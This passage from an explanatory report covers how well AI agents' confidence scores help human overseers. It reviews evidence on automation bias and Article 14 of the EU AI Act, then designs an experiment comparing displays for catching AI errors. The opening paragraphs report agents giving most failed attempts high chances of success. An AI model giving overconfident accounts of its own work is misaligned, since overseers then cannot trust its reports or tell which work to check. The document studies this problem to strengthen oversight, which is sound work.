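Looking for bugs first made the estimates less overconfident. When the agents only reviewed the finished work, they gave 72% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success. When they had to look for bugs, that share fell to 45%. If an organisation automatically accepted everything scored 70% or more, the bug search would lead it to accept about 27 fewer of every 100 failed attempts. The search also raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

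For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, looking for bugs lowered the estimates for successes and failures by about the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues could have improved calibration more by adjusting the original scores with a formula, which cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But such a formula leaves the order of the scores unchanged. With an AUROC of 0.58, most corrected estimates would be fairly close to 35%. They would be accurate on average but give the overseer very little help in deciding which work to check.

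An overseer who treated falling confidence as a warning of trouble would get warnings on Claude Opus 4.5's successful tasks as well as its failed ones. The model's average confidence estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three-quarters, and the average fall was larger on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

Data analysis has a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an AI supervisor reviewed another agent's analysis and estimated how often repeating it with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only moderately (0.34) with the results of actual repeats. When the data contained no real pattern, the correlation fell to 0.18. Repeating the analysis several times would be a better check, though it would take more resources.

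Users of agents also get little of the feedback that helps people learn to correct for a miscalibrated confidence score. Someone who assigns an agent a day's work may see only one outcome for hundreds of steps, and a subtle fault may pass tests and go unnoticed for months. Organisations could collect outcomes centrally and use them to adjust the scores, instead of expecting each user to learn how much to discount a score.

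### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require developers to take automation bias into account. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in education, asylum decisions and medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule that output, and stop the system.

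The article has not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this part of the Act to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as education and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

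Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a confidence score or evidence that people catch errors. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that it only requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, which also depends on how the deployer (the organisation using the system) assigns and manages the work. Deployers have a separate duty to choose competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the rule to be hard to enforce, because showing that someone relied too much on an AI requires knowing what the right decision was.

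Making overseers aware of automation bias may not achieve much. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it, and the milder warning in Kunar and Watson's experiments made little difference. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to the latest research. The standards could go further by having providers test whether overseers catch errors when using the display that will be sold.

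### A test of three displays

Such a test should report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues did this in an experiment with logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on 60% of the questions.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI's right answers accepted | AI's wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
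|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When people saw probabilities, they corrected 7.5 percentage points more of the AI's errors but accepted 7.5 points fewer of its right answers, so looking only at the errors would make the probabilities seem more helpful than they were. People did much better on both measures when they saw the AI's explanations, probably because they could check the logic for themselves. But on the picture puzzles, people who saw explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, so the best display for one task may be a bad choice for another.

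*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those trials. The displays changed how often people followed the AI's advice, but not how well they separated good advice from bad.

A basic test would randomly assign overseers to three groups. One would see only the AI's answer, another would see the answer and the AI's confidence score, and the third would see the evidence the AI found (sources or quotations) but not its answer or score. In the DeepMind study, evidence alone was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy.

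The cases should be real outputs from the system, errors included, with their original scores. Made-up errors and scores can't show whether the actual score is useful. The researchers need to know the right answer to every case, and each participant should get a different selection from a large pool, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual cases.

For each group, the researchers would measure:

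- errors caught, the share of cases where the AI was wrong and the person's final answer was right
- right answers lost, the share of cases where the AI was right and the person's final answer was wrong

They should also report errors caught at high and low scores separately, because a score can shift people's attention from one to the other.

The stricter measures of over-reliance, such as the one in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, need each person's answer from before they see the AI's. But asking for that answer turns every display into a judgment-first design, which can itself change how people respond. It's better to add a fourth group that works without AI and compare the groups' averages.

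The number of people needed depends on how many AI errors they judge. Suppose people catch 30% of errors with no display, which is close to the 27.5% in the logic experiment, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are these two rates, each group has to judge about

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

errors. Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. That gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 354.

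Two adjustments make the number larger. First, the test compares the score with no display and the evidence with no display, so each comparison should use a stricter 2.5% limit, which raises *z*₁ to 2.24. Second, decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so eight decisions from one person provide less information than one decision from each of eight people. To account for this, the researchers should multiply the number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is how many errors each person judges and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions by the same person. The table assumes that each person reviews 40 cases, 8 of them wrong.

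| Assumption | Errors judged per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, unrelated decisions | 354 | 45 |
| Two comparisons, unrelated decisions | 428 | 54 |
| Two comparisons, correlation of 0.1 | 728 | 91 |
| Two comparisons, correlation of 0.2 | 1,028 | 129 |

If the correlation is 0.1, the three groups need 273 people in total. A small pilot could estimate the actual correlation. Each group in the logic experiment judged only 80 errors, so at best the experiment could detect differences of about 21 points or more. Most published experiments on experts are even smaller.

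The researchers should decide in advance how to weigh errors caught against right answers lost. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of its outputs in normal use, and showing the confidence score raises the share of errors people catch by 10 percentage points and the share of right answers they lose by 2. For every 1,000 outputs, people would catch 10 more errors but lose 18 more right answers. The display would be worth using only if a missed error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a lost right answer.

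Errors are still much more common in this test than in many jobs. If the AI were wrong on 2% of cases, each person would have to review 400 cases to see 8 errors, and might become less careful along the way. Organisations could study this by planting errors in people's ordinary work and recording, for each display, how the share they catch changes over weeks.
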